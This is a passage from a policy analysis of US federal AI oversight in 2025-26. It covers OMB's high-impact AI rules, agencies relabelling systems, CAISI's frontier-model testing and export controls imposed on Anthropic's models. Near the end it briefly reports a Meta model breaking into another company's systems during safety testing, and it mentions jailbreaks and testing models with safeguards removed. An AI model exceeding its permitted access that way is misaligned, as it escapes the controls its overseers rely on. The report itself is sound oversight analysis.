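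The June 2025 cloud deadline fell during these departures, so some agencies may have missed it partly because fewer people were available to help them, though nobody has shown this. Such cuts probably disrupt automated scanning less than expert assessments, which DHS was already struggling to complete in 2019 and caught up on partly by adding staff. A coordinator is weaker without budget authority over other agencies, and if it also can't protect its own budget, it may lose the ability to check on them at all.

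### What an AI coordinator could copy

The 2015 method would suit some AI systems quite well. A coordinator could send an agency's public benefits chatbot a standard set of questions, report the wrong answers, set a deadline and test it again. It would have to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answer to the same question can be right one day and wrong the next. The coordinator and the agency would also need to agree on what counts as a wrong answer, which is harder than agreeing on whether a server has a known flaw.

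Most AI systems that affect people's rights or safety don't have a public page to test. For example, a model that helps decide which benefit claims to investigate runs inside the agency, on data that outsiders can't see. The coordinator would need access to the model or a monitoring tool on the agency's network, and CISA's experience suggests that installing such a tool everywhere takes many years.

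An impact assessment is harder still to check. A coordinator can easily confirm that the document exists and has the right headings, but to judge its quality, someone has to know how the agency uses the system and whom it could harm. This is more like DHS's expert assessments than its scans, and DHS completed only about half of the expert assessments. A sensible coordinator would check a sample in depth, starting with the riskiest systems, rather than rely entirely on agencies' own reports, as much of federal AI oversight now does.

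Document checks also depend on cooperation, because an agency can refuse to hand over files. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September 2026, reviewed whether agencies had protected their data when they gave access to the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO could not establish the full extent of the access at six agencies, and that two of them challenged its authority to investigate. Scanning public websites requires less cooperation, since an agency can't easily hide them from a scanner.

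The email episode probably has a close parallel in AI, because many agencies buy their models and can't retrain them. If a model has a fault, an order to 50 agencies may achieve less than one conversation with the supplier. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, can put pressure on suppliers. FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would make new rules on finding and repairing flaws mandatory by December 7, 2026, to match CISA's June directive. A supplier that wants to keep its federal customers then has its own reason to comply.

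Agencies also have more to gain from fixing a security flaw than from fixing many AI faults. An agency that leaves a server open to attack may lose its own data and spend months cleaning up. But if its AI system wrongly flags someone for fraud, most of the harm falls on that person, and the agency may never find out. An AI coordinator with the same legal powers as DHS should therefore expect less voluntary effort from agencies, and would need better checks or stronger penalties to get the same results.

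## The US budget office's AI rules for federal agencies

OMB has more power over agencies' money than any other office in the executive branch, and it also writes the AI safety baseline for civilian agencies. This makes it a good test of budget authority. If budget authority were enough to secure compliance, these agencies should follow the baseline well.

OMB also convenes and chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which has no budget authority. Its members are the chief AI officers of 24 large agencies and representatives of a few other offices, who share templates and examples and help agencies carry out OMB's rules. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) note in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* that such councils influence what agencies work on but do not directly implement policy. The council can do little to an agency that ignores it, so any real pressure has to come from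 OMB.

### What the two memoranda require

In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued its first AI baseline, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as M-24-10. It covered AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply a set of minimum practices to each use of such AI or end that use.

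On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21. The new memorandum kept most of the structure but combined "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, *high-impact AI*, and gave agencies another year to comply. Neither set of practices binds the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The 2024 national security framework uses much the same test. OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs.

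An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before deployment, it must test the system against realistic conditions. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can query the model and study its answers. The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

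The other five practices mostly apply once the system is running. The agency monitors it for harm, trains the people who operate it and keeps suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal, where appropriate, and users and the public need a way to send feedback.

M-24-10 required agencies to test whether a rights-impacting system performed much worse for some demographic groups, and to consult affected communities. M-25-21 has agencies describe how they will deal with unlawful discrimination but does not require them to compare results between groups.

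Both memoranda require an agency to stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices. However, the agency itself judges whether it has complied, and M-25-21 specifies no penalty, financial or otherwise, for continuing to use a noncompliant system.

The two memoranda differ most in how an agency can avoid the practices.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
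| Who can decide that a use on OMB's list is exempt | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB receives that decision | Within 30 days | On request |
| Who can waive a practice | The chief AI officer, who reports it to OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Extensions | Up to one year, with OMB's approval | No provision |
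| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

M-25-21 is a little inconsistent about how exemptions are reported. Under its main text, chief AI officers give exemption decisions to OMB on request, but a summary at the end lists these decisions among the items agencies must report directly. The memo also requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* then set a procedure and a deadline for publishing waivers, but not for publishing the reasons behind an exemption.

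### Compliance before the 2026 deadline

Agencies had a poor record even on simpler AI requirements. In December 2023, GAO found that 10 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. These requirements were mostly paperwork, such as listing the agency's AI uses and planning how to update the list, so technical difficulty doesn't explain much of the failure. Only 5 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had given complete information on each use.

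OMB was partly to blame. It had not yet issued the guidance on buying and using AI that a 2020 law required, so agencies could not write plans for following it.

Agencies met the publication requirement in M-24-10 much more often than a similar one in a 2019 executive order, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). Only 5 of 40 agencies published the AI plans that the 2019 order required. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI.

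OMB achieved this without publicly threatening anyone's budget. It gave agencies a template and a deadline, and anyone could check an agency's website for the plan. But publishing a plan is far easier than testing a system, and the improvement may not have lasted. Agencies owed a second round of plans by September 30, 2025, along with new AI strategies. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, reports finding neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, so some of these documents were probably late.

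M-24-10 let an agency ask OMB for one extension of up to a year if it could not feasibly bring a particular use into line with the minimum practices by December 2024. OMB then replaced the memorandum and gave every agency until April 2026, 16 months after the original deadline, without requiring them to justify the delay for any particular system. Although a new administration is entitled to rewrite its predecessor's rules, agencies that had rushed to meet the first deadline gained little by it, and others may have learned to wait.

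### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development projects.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. The full 2024 inventory had 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, or 16.5%, so agencies flagged more uses but a smaller share. They also listed 110 uses in a category OMB presumes to be high-impact but judged that these uses were not. Including them would have raised the high-impact total by about a quarter.

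Most AI uses that had the label before the wording changed kept it afterward. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses from 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of those labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (about 85%) were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight uses gained the label. The matching misses any use that an agency renamed, so the real number of changes could be higher.

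The information about safeguards was much worse. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required details or had a safeguard still "in progress". Brookings published this figure on April 15, 2026, less than two weeks after the deadline, so it may largely describe agencies that had not yet finished. A blank entry can also mean an agency did the work but didn't report it. Even so, OMB had promised to review the submissions for the required information, and it published an inventory with gaps for most of the high-impact uses in operation.

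### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 3 deadline.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most to do, with 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in all nine compliance fields for each, and it retired four other uses or moved them back to development. This is the best result FedScoop reported, but it relies on the VA's own account of its compliance. Most of the nine fields are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system, and a completed form doesn't show how good the test was.

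NASA's case shows the problem with relying on an agency's word. A spokesperson told FedScoop that NASA's one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but the agency's own inventory showed that NASA was still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed an independent review.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, leaving one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for its other two. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, published an inventory that did not sort its uses by risk.

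Two agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI systems. In April, the Department of Energy removed it from Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related tool at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA removed it from an AI system for managing records. The EPA's one remaining high-impact use in operation had not yet met all the requirements.

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop. Homeland Security and Justice matter most because only the VA reported more high-impact uses. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and confirm their identity against a database. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since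 everyone had known about the deadline. Without the updates, the public couldn't tell whether the departments should have switched off any of their high-impact systems, though the systems may have had safeguards.

FedScoop described only one waiver. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver.

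Questions about how agencies label their AI uses have continued since April. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Much of the SBA's work is backing loans, and OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on loan applications. The inspector general has at least looked at the labels from outside the programme offices, though the conclusion doesn't show that the SBA mislabelled any particular system.

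FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies across the government that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The two positions are compatible if a person makes the decision and the AI only helps. But an agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices can now cite another central office in its defence.

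### Four ways to meet or avoid the rule

An agency with a high-impact use can do the required work, stop using the system, relabel the use, or get permission not to comply. The first two make the public safer if the agency does them properly. The VA seems to have mostly done the required work, and Labor says it stopped using systems that fell short.

An agency that stops using a system can move it back to development, where it doesn't have to meet the practices until it is deployed again. That is reasonable if nobody is using the system. The exemption for pilots is harder to judge because pilots may affect real people. M-25-21 exempts pilots "of limited scale and duration" but sets no maximum for either. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development, so a broad reading of "pilot" could exempt a lot of AI.

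An agency that wants to skip a required practice now needs a waiver from its chief AI officer. The officer can grant one only after finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to OMB, certify every year that it is still valid and publish a summary. To have a presumed high-impact use declared not high-impact, an official only has to write to the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the decision if it asks. This difference probably helps explain why agencies declared 110 presumed high-impact uses exempt but rarely granted waivers, although many of the 110 may simply not have met the definition.

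When an exemption is easy to get, an agency can relabel its AI use to qualify, instead of complying or openly breaking the rules and risking a penalty. It then has reason to comply only if complying is less burdensome than both alternatives.

Suppose compliance costs an agency 10, the penalty for a breach is 15, and an agency that openly ignores the rule has an 80% chance of paying the penalty. Ignoring the rule has an expected cost of 0.8 × 15 = 12, so the agency complies. But suppose relabelling the system costs only 1 in paperwork, with a 10% chance that someone overturns the label and imposes the penalty. Relabelling then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5, so the agency relabels.

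Tripling the penalty to 45 raises the expected cost of relabelling only to 5.5, still less than the 10 it costs to comply. If OMB instead kept the penalty at 15 but raised the chance of overturning a bad label to 70%, relabelling would cost 11.5 and the agency would comply. This example uses made-up numbers and treats the agency as caring only about cost, but it shows why a bigger budget threat might do little here except encourage agencies to look harder for labels that avoid the rules.

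### How to tell whether a new label is right

Some of the changes look sensible. Copilot is a general assistant that drafts text and summarises documents, and a laboratory that uses it for office work isn't making decisions about anyone's rights. Energy may have been too cautious the first time. But the new label would be wrong if staff used Copilot to decide, for example, who could enter a secure building.

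The 32 downgrades that Brookings found are more worrying because nine involved law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded systems help sort threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

An auditor could test that reason by sampling low-ranked threat reports and checking when, if ever, someone read them. If agents promptly read every report, the system's ranking may not matter much. But if they have time for only the top fifth, the ranking in effect determines which threats go unread.

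For a system that recommends a decision, the auditor could check how often staff reject the recommendation and how long they spend on each case. A caseworker who accepts 99% of recommendations after 30 seconds each is probably relying on the AI, whatever the procedure manual requires. But the recommendations might be very good, so the auditor should include some clearly wrong ones and see whether staff catch them.

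The timing of a label change is also useful evidence. If an agency changed a label just before the deadline but did not change the system or how staff used it, it should be able to explain what it had misunderstood. The written justification should predate the new label and describe the particular system.

Comparing offices can also reveal mistakes. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated uses as exempt when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled some uses high-impact even though the output was not the sole basis for a decision. "Principal" and "sole" are different tests, so both offices could be right. It is harder to justify the different labels that two Justice Department offices gave to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The government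 has previously linked PATTERN to eligibility for early release.

### Should agencies decide for themselves?

The agency usually knows best how its staff use a system. OMB's staff can't easily judge from Washington whether a doctor at a VA hospital relies on an AI's reading of a scan or barely glances at it. If OMB had to approve every label in an inventory of 3,600 uses, agencies might wait months for answers about harmless tools. The delay may also harm patients if a hospital can't use a tool that would have found a tumour.

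A narrow category can also improve safety. If an agency has three people who can evaluate AI and they must assess every office chatbot, they will have less time for the system that flags benefit fraud. The waiver rule has a similar rationale, since an agency might save lives during a flood by using a new prediction tool before finishing every assessment.

Critics object mainly to the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop it was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks the test confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Most high-impact systems inform a person who then decides, and it can be very hard to tell whether the AI's output or the person's own judgment was the principal basis for the decision. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the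 decision-making process.

Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would cover far more systems, including some with a trivial role. She is also partly defending her own side's policy. In 2024, OMB told agencies to consider whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings notes that the 2024 inventory also used a broader phrase, whether the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The narrow test therefore predates the Trump administration, which relies on it more heavily.

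The better objection is that the official who applies the test and decides a system is exempt may work for the office that wants to use it. Under M-25-21, that official doesn't have to be the chief AI officer. Agencies could still make the first decision, since they can act quickly and have local knowledge, if someone independent regularly checked a sample. Inspectors general could do this, and the SBA's has begun to, but M-25-21 doesn't currently require independent checks.

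### Chief AI officers without much time or money

The baseline depends heavily on each agency's chief AI officer, and most of these officers have another job. Of the 80 that Wang and colleagues identified in 2024, 89% also held a post such as chief information officer or chief data officer. Officers in smaller agencies told the researchers this was a sensible use of limited resources, while those in larger agencies saw benefits in a full-time role. An officer who also runs the agency's computer systems already knows its data and its people, but may also be responsible for deploying AI quickly.

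Only one agency had hired its officer from outside government. One officer interviewed thought the council had too little knowledge of AI, which matters because the council mainly contributes advice.

Denford and colleagues say the council's focus has since shifted towards putting AI into use. They found that 89% of the Trump-era members had come from a government job, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. This is weak evidence, since they identified only nine Trump-era members and classified the two groups differently. They argue more convincingly from the policies that OMB under Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI within a common system of safeguards, while under Trump it wants them to adopt AI faster and treats the safeguards as support for that goal. They think agencies will now move at different speeds, which helps the well-staffed ones and could leave the others behind.

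The council could help the weaker agencies by spreading methods that work. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges identified by experts. GAO suggested the council as one place for agencies to share solutions.

Advice doesn't replace staff, however. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, during a hiring drive. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, there were only 160 listings for full-time posts requiring AI expertise. Many of the 2024 hires were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the government began to cut its workforce. Nobody knows how many of them left.

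The cuts may also affect the practices themselves. M-25-21 requires human oversight suited to each high-impact use, but an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considers keeping a human in the loop untenable because of the cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough staff for this oversight can stop using the AI, but it may have adopted the AI because it was short of staff.

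### Money that OMB has not used

OMB could use its legal power over agencies' technology funds to punish those that break AI safety rules. But there seems to be no public case of OMB withholding an agency's money, or attaching conditions to it, for that reason. OMB settles many budget questions privately, so it may have applied pressure that never became known. GAO says OMB also declined to meet with GAO auditors for their 2025 review of federal AI requirements, which makes OMB's methods harder to assess from outside.

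OMB may lack the will to impose such a penalty. M-25-21 instructs agencies to adopt AI quickly and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". In April 2026 OMB's deputy director for management publicly welcomed the spread of chatbots to large numbers of federal employees. Cutting an agency's technology budget over a missing impact assessment would slow the adoption OMB wants, and the agency might lose the staff who would have written the assessment.

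OMB also lacks information, because it relies mostly on what agencies enter in their AI inventories, whereas Homeland Security can scan agencies' public servers itself. A budget examiner can't fairly penalise an agency for a wrong label without knowing that the label is wrong.

Money has probably mattered mostly because agencies lacked it. In its compliance plan for M-24-10, the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Wang and colleagues found that 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI money for 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, those that did ask requested an average of just $270,000 for their chief AI officer's work. Agencies submitted those requests at about the time OMB issued M-24-10, so they had little chance to budget for it.

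By contrast, the AI itself has become very cheap. In 2025 several leading companies agreed to offer their models to federal agencies for $1 or less for a year, FedScoop reported. Agencies still had to find the money to test the models, train their staff and handle appeals.

OMB can offer agencies some help through the Technology Modernization Fund, which it runs with the General Services Administration. The fund has supported $51 million of AI-related projects, including $10 million for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. But agencies generally have to repay the money from later savings or appropriations, which Brookings reports may deter some of them. Loans are poorly suited to safety testing because it rarely produces savings that an agency can identify.

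OMB could make a more believable threat by limiting it to a single system. It could release an agency's technology budget as usual but add a footnote, as the DNI's staff did, barring the agency from spending the money on a particular high-impact tool until someone has independently reviewed it. The agency would lose the use of one tool rather than a large part of its budget, so OMB would have less reason to hold back.

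## US government testing of frontier AI models

OMB can threaten an agency's technology budget, but it has no such power over Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The government could cancel its contracts to buy AI from them, but they would still have their other customers.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

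The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI depends on developers to let it test their models. The institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards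 or none.

Those versions are useful because an ordinary model may refuse to help with a cyberattack. A refusal shows that the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. CAISI can therefore learn much more about a model than CISA learns about an agency by scanning its websites. But CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release.

CAISI also has little money. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

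Voluntary testing had still given the government access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, before anyone threatened the labs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that labs could share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would give the government time to respond without a new law. In the condition for compliance, B is the expert testing and reputation for care that a lab gains by sharing a model, and C is the staff time it gives up. C is far larger when a lab keeps a finished model off the market, so a lab's willingness to share is weak evidence that it would also delay a release.

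### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second arrangement, this one for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

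The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and a model whose capabilities are above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The government's access comes before release to those partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days.

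CAISI has a small role under the order. The lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five companies. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had the most open record of testing of any office, and the pause took away much of its power to publish, which was one of its few ways to apply pressure.

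The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Going by the order alone, a developer could decline to take part and still release its model. PBS quotes a White House post: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen.

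### June and July 2026

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter covered exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

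Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models might reach such services, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military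 intelligence* (2026).

The department did not publish the letter or say publicly what Anthropic would have to fix. Anthropic said the concern was "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and that these were minor and also found in other models. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

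On June 26, Lutnick used the same export powers to lift part of the restriction. Organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on unspecified "protocols and standards". He kept the right to change the list at any time.

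That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government seems to have used no legal power. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI did not announce any test that GPT-5.6 had to pass before a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

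Commerce had by then dropped the controls on Anthropic, whose models returned on July 1. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. This was the closest the episode came to a public safety condition, and almost any developer could say it already did this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

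### Borrowing a sanction

In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global (2026).

A testing body that can't impose penalties can still gain compliance if another agency can impose them. CAISI or the NSA finds out what a model can do, which raises p, the chance of detection. The export control bureau can take the model off the market, which makes S, the possible loss, very large. A developer that would ignore CAISI on its own has to consider what the bureau might do with CAISI's findings.

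The probability q that someone acts on a finding was also unusually high. A DNI who withheld an agency's funds would have had to worry about OMB, Congress and the President. Kessler said that Lutnick's letter had needed no review by other departments, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. CAISI and the bureau are also both in Lutnick's department, so he could receive the test results and impose the penalty himself. The NSA is in another department and would have to persuade Lutnick to act.

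The penalty is stronger than its length suggests. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, while a developer that cooperates may give the government up to 30. But the developer can use that time to finish its own preparations, whereas a forced withdrawal cuts off paying customers without warning. Anthropic also could not know on June 12 that it would get its models back in under three weeks.

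OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the threat influenced other companies. OpenAI gave up a planned public launch two weeks after a competitor lost its two best models. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note. That seems likely, but OpenAI had also cooperated with government testers since 2024, wanted federal business, and may have had its own concerns about the model, so this one launch can't show how much the threat affected its decision.

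However, CAISI relies on a sanction it doesn't control. It can't make Lutnick act on a bad result, or stop him from acting without one. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed Anthropic's models, he said assessing them was CAISI's job. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. CAISI could settle this by publishing any findings, but the administration had told it to stop publishing.

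### Complying without knowing the rule

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, and on August 4 the White House went through it with a group of companies. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several offices take part, so a developer may not know whose objection would count.

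Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Companies outside the meetings did not know what it contained, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A small lab can't budget for a review if it doesn't know whether its next model will need one.

Keeping the standard secret also means that a developer can comply only by asking officials what they want and doing it, whereas an agency that gets a CISA directive knows which flaw to fix and by when. The developer's model may well end up safer, but nobody outside can tell whether two developers had to meet the same standard. The government has shown that it can get a company to accept a request, which is easier than enforcing a baseline.

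Leaving out open models creates another gap. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer can't withdraw one as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The best of them are Chinese. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a lobbyist on two Chinese model families: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." The United States can't use a voluntary agreement or an export licence to hold back a model that a Chinese company has already put online.

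The review may also come too late. Officials were reportedly encouraging companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, wants developers to disclose any system above the benchmark, whatever its stage of development, because a lab can use a powerful model internally without planning to release it. In August, Nolan reported that Meta had become the third major lab to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A contractor's mistake had given the model internet access. Reviewing a nearly finished model would do little to prevent accidents during earlier tests.

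### A doubtful power that still worked

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that export law reaches as far as Lutnick applied it. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it questions and gets answers, but never receives the model. The export control bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power. The regulation on military intelligence is also tied to particular countries, and the government had never before used it to require a licence for every foreigner.

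An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the case may end without a ruling on the main question. The next developer would then face the same threat with the law unsettled.

In theory, the threat should be weaker because a court might strike down the order. Anthropic still negotiated, and its technical staff were at the Commerce Department within three days. A lawsuit can take months or years, while a frontier model may have a better competitor within weeks, so a developer may give in to an order it expects to defeat eventually. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in law, but a private letter to one company is harder to challenge, especially if the government withdraws it after 18 days.

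Developers could also weaken the threat by checking their users' nationality. Export law affected Anthropic's American customers only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that could do so could obey the same letter and keep its US service running. It would still lose its foreign customers and the work of its foreign staff, so the penalty would be smaller but substantial.

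### Whose priorities

The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. Lutnick may have acted only because of the danger he described, and the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But without a published standard, neither side can show whether the government treated Anthropic worse than its competitors.

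The centre's report also describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. No one has reported anything like this. Concern about discretion extends beyond the President's opponents. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation concluded on June 26, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system.

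The Commerce Department's priorities could also shift towards doing nothing. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind Biden's export rule on AI, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later it imposed a control that was in some ways broader. A future secretary who disliked such controls could stop sending letters, and CAISI would again have to rely on voluntary cooperation. CAISI would have no way to contest that decision, since it never had the power itself.

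### Reasons for secrecy and discretion

The government has some good reasons to keep parts of this confidential. A published cyber benchmark could show hostile states which capabilities worry US officials most, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. A list of trusted partners would tell attackers which companies hold the most powerful hacking tools. The government says it compiled that list from confidential customer lists.

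The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, yet the White House is keeping the whole framework secret. When Axios asked about this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official replied that unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that the trigger for a review might be classified, but recommends combining it with tests for dangerous capabilities, reporting of incidents and checks for important changes after training.

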